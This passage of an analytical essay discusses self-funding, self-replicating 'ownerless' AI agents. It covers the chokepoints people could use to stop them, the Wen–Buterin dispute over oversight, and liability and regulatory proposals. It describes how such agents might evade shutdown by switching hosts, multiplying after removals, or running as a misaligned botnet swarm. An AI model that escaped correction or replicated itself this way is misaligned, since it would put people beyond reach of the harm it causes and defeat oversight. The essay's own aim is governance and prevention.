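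Ethereum's developers are also working to make it harder for one participant to block a payment. ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026) describes a proposed upgrade under which several randomly chosen participants could each require the next block to include certain transactions. This would protect both people's and AI agents' payments from censorship. It wouldn't stop a majority from adopting new rules, as one did in 2016.

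### The other people an agent depends on

Most attempts to stop an agent would probably start with the businesses that serve it.

| Who | What they supply | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Model providers | The answers that guide the agent's decisions | Close its account or refuse certain requests |
| Computing hosts | Machines to run on | Switch the machines off |
| Chip makers | Processors, including sealed hardware | Restrict sales or stop vouching for a faulty design |
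| Exchanges and currency issuers | Ways to hold and convert money | Refuse or freeze funds |
| Online platforms | Customers and an audience | Suspend accounts or remove listings |

Hu and Fangting expect control of ownerless agents to work this way and call it "quarantine rather than culling". The agent might still exist as files and a balance, but it couldn't do much.

An agent needs a model, a machine and a way to pay. People can stop it by cutting off any one of these completely. One host's refusal to run the agent achieves little if another host will accept its money. Some controls are also slow to take effect. If a chip maker refuses new orders, the chips it has already sold will still work for years.

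Qu and colleagues argue that central control makes self-sovereign agents rarer but can't rule them out, and they say the same of legal penalties. Penalties may deter companies but not people who are anonymous, ideologically motivated or malicious. Qu and colleagues would rather change the conditions that agents work in, for example by monitoring for unusual patterns in who rents computing power, or by requiring a human check in sensitive settings.

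Their reply is hard to dispute as a claim about what is possible. Police haven't eliminated counterfeit money either. But most of the dangers, including a runaway, depend on how many agents there are, so keeping the population small would still help. A small population also gives selection little variety to work on. Governments keep counterfeiting rare enough for people to trust banknotes, and keeping ownerless agents similarly rare would be well worth doing.

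Reducing the agents to a few is less reassuring if the survivors can multiply again. In the earlier example, where each agent pays for a copy every ten days, one survivor becomes 1,024 agents in a hundred days. A single campaign of removals would therefore keep numbers down for only about three months. People would have to keep removing agents indefinitely, as they do with rats. They could probably manage this, but the work would be unnecessary if such agents didn't exist. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, so for now it would be easier to prevent them than to control them later.

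### The dispute between Wen and Buterin

In February 2026, Sigil Wen and Vitalik Buterin, who both work on blockchains, argued publicly about whether anyone should build agents like these. Wen's case for Automaton is that agents should be able to buy what they need without a person opening the account. Conway Research writes that the most intelligent systems ever built can't buy a five-dollar server because they have no means to act for themselves. In a manifesto quoted in CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, Wen predicts that AI agents will soon greatly outnumber people on the internet, and that some will act entirely on their own.

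Wen wants limits on what these agents do. Automaton's rules forbid harm and fraud, and they allow agents to earn income only from honest work that others choose to pay for. On this view, an agent doesn't need a supervisor's permission because its customers can stop paying.

Buterin replied on 19 February, "Bro, this is wrong." His main objection was that Wen was lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI, roughly how far an AI can go before a human reaction corrects it. Suppose an agent acts every five minutes and makes a harmful mistake once in a thousand actions. Someone who reviews its work daily will check 288 actions at a time and find a mistake every three or four days, while someone who reviews it monthly will check 8,640 and find eight or nine mistakes, some of which may have led to others. An agent with no reviewer gets corrected only if a mistake costs it money.

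Buterin thought that for now the result would be "slop" rather than solutions to people's problems, but that once AI became powerful enough to be dangerous, it would maximise the risk of an "irreversible anti-human outcome". In January 2025 he had similarly warned that independent self-replicating AI could permanently disempower people, and said he preferred AI that works like a "mecha suit" for the human mind. He doesn't think anyone can prevent rapid progress, so, like Vinge with his avalanche, he wants people to concentrate on its direction.

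Customers give an agent the human feedback that Wen's case requires, but only about what they bought. A stranger who receives the agent's spam can't take their business elsewhere, as a customer who gets a bad report can. Buterin's objection is therefore strongest where the harm falls on people outside the sale, and weakest for an agent that does simple, checkable work for willing buyers. Human involvement also doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. CryptoRank reports that the lending service Moonwell lost $1.78 million through an error in code that an Anthropic model had partly written.

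Buterin also objected that Automaton isn't sovereign, because it relies on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As EtherWorld points out, adding a wallet to a centralised AI system doesn't make it decentralised. But if those two companies can cut off Automaton's models, people have a good way to stop it, which makes the irreversible outcome Buterin fears less likely. He can consistently object to both the false advertising and the goal, but an agent that ran entirely on independent machines would meet his standard for decentralisation and, by his own argument, be more dangerous.

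The developer Nader Dabit defended the project as an experiment, arguing that many advances in cryptocurrency began as something strange that few people understood. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, sympathises with both sides and wants more such experiments in controlled settings. That seems sensible, because researchers can keep the power to switch agents off, as the OpenLife team did, and still learn whether the agents earn honestly under financial pressure, whereas giving up that power would mainly test whether anyone could regain it.

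### Who answers for an ownerless agent

Courts don't treat AI software as a legal person, so they look for a developer, a business that deployed it or an operator to hold liable. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge allowed a product liability claim against a chatbot's developers to proceed after a teenager's suicide. This approach works less well when the developer is dead or unknown, or when the agent that did the harm is a much-altered copy of the one the developer released.

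One option is to give such agents a *limited legal personality*, somewhat like a company's. A court could fine an agent or order it to stop, and the law could require it to carry insurance or deposit a bond. This would give victims a party to claim against, and the agent may be the only one that still has money. The agent would not need feelings or a right to vote for this to work.

Developers could use an agent's legal liability to avoid their own. Suppose a developer releases an agent with $500 in its wallet and it does $100,000 of damage. If only the agent is liable, the victims get at most $500, and the developer may keep whatever the agent earned before. Qu and colleagues therefore propose that courts be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds. Under their proposal, people who enabled or profited from the agent would remain liable for the remaining damages, especially if they left out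 required safeguards.

This is better than full personhood, but an agent's assets can be hard to seize. If only the agent has the key to its wallet, a court order can't open it, and the court needs help from an exchange or a currency issuer. A bond paid in advance avoids this problem because someone else already holds the money. But the agents most likely to cause trouble wouldn't volunteer a bond, so hosts or payment services would have to require one before serving them.

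ERC-42424, Hu and Fangting's fictional inheritance standard, would avoid the problem by ensuring that every agent always has an owner. If no named heir claims a dead owner's agent, a community of verified humans votes on a new owner. If too few people vote, the agent passes to a commons that the community governs. The standard also covers lost keys and organisations whose members are no longer active.

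A blockchain can't detect a death, so the scheme needs trusted witnesses. They could declare a living owner dead and let a thief inherit, or conceal a real death so that whoever holds the keys keeps the profits. Worse, if a valuable agent passes to an heir automatically when its owner dies, the heir has a reason to want the owner dead. Ordinary inheritance creates the same motive, but probate courts and police investigate suspicious deaths before heirs can count on keeping the money. Hu and Fangting add safeguards, including a waiting period in which the supposedly dead owner can object, and observe that each one brings back an institution that blockchains were meant to replace.

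An heir might also refuse to take over the agent. If owners are liable for what their agents do, few people will want a loss-making agent with a history of complaints. Developers can also leave the rule out of their agents. A more modest rule might work better. Hosts could require a living, identified customer to renew each contract, say once a year, and switch the agent off if nobody does. This relies on hosts rather than on the blockchain, and some would ignore it, but it would deal with the ordinary case of an agent whose owner died and left no instructions.

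Hu and Fangting's comparison with feral animals also applies to liability. An owner is usually responsible for the harm a domestic animal does, but nobody is responsible for a feral one. Laws against abandoning pets therefore target the moment when the owner lets the animal go. Similarly, the law could punish people who deliberately release an ownerless agent, which is easier than finding someone to blame years later.

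### What rules for laboratories would reach

The main proposals of 2026 to slow down AI concern laboratories. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei asked companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic governments to coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and the United States to seek agreement with authoritarian states. In November he proposed five elements for legislation:

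- risk assessments when a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally
- compulsory testing, with a government power to block releases and training
- evaluators inside companies
- a speed limit on AI that improves AI
- limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

None of this is law yet. The public affairs professor Steven Cohen told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any such bill.

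The speed limit most directly addresses a runaway. Nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones until a waiting period had passed. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh notes. A fixed wait slows progress far more when a generation takes a week than when it takes a year. It also rules out the speed explosion, in which the time per generation shrinks towards zero. A hundredfold gain takes 49 generations at 10 per cent each, so the waits alone would add up to almost two years at 14 days each, or eight years at 60 days. But the rule wouldn't limit the size of each improvement, so one very large jump could still surprise everyone.

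It makes sense to begin with laboratories, since they have nearly all the money and computing that a runaway would need. The effect on self-funding agents would be mostly indirect. An agent that rents a frontier model would get one that evaluators had tested for loss of control, and the model's provider would have to disclose serious incidents. According to Parekh, Amodei also thinks that companies that follow the rules should remain open to lawsuits. That might give victims of an ownerless agent someone to sue if the model itself was defective.

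An agent running an older, freely downloadable model would escape nearly all of this, as would a group training a model well behind the frontier. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers limits based on what a model can do over limits on computing power. Such a limit could in principle apply to a model trained on thousands of scattered machines, which a rule about large data centres might miss, but somebody would have to find the model and test it.

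In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a misaligned swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Such a swarm would run on hijacked computers rather than rented ones, so closing its accounts wouldn't be enough to stop it. The forecast is his judgement, but it describes a lasting loss of control that requires neither a blockchain nor a further rise in intelligence. He proposes catching the problem at the company that trains the agents.

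The same applies to models that anyone can download. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but neither it nor a government can recall every copy of a published one. Amodei's proposed power to block "commercial model releases" might or might not cover free downloads. If lawmakers want the rules to affect ownerless agents, they should state explicitly whether free downloads are covered, because testing a dangerous model after it is published can't keep it out of the agents' reach.
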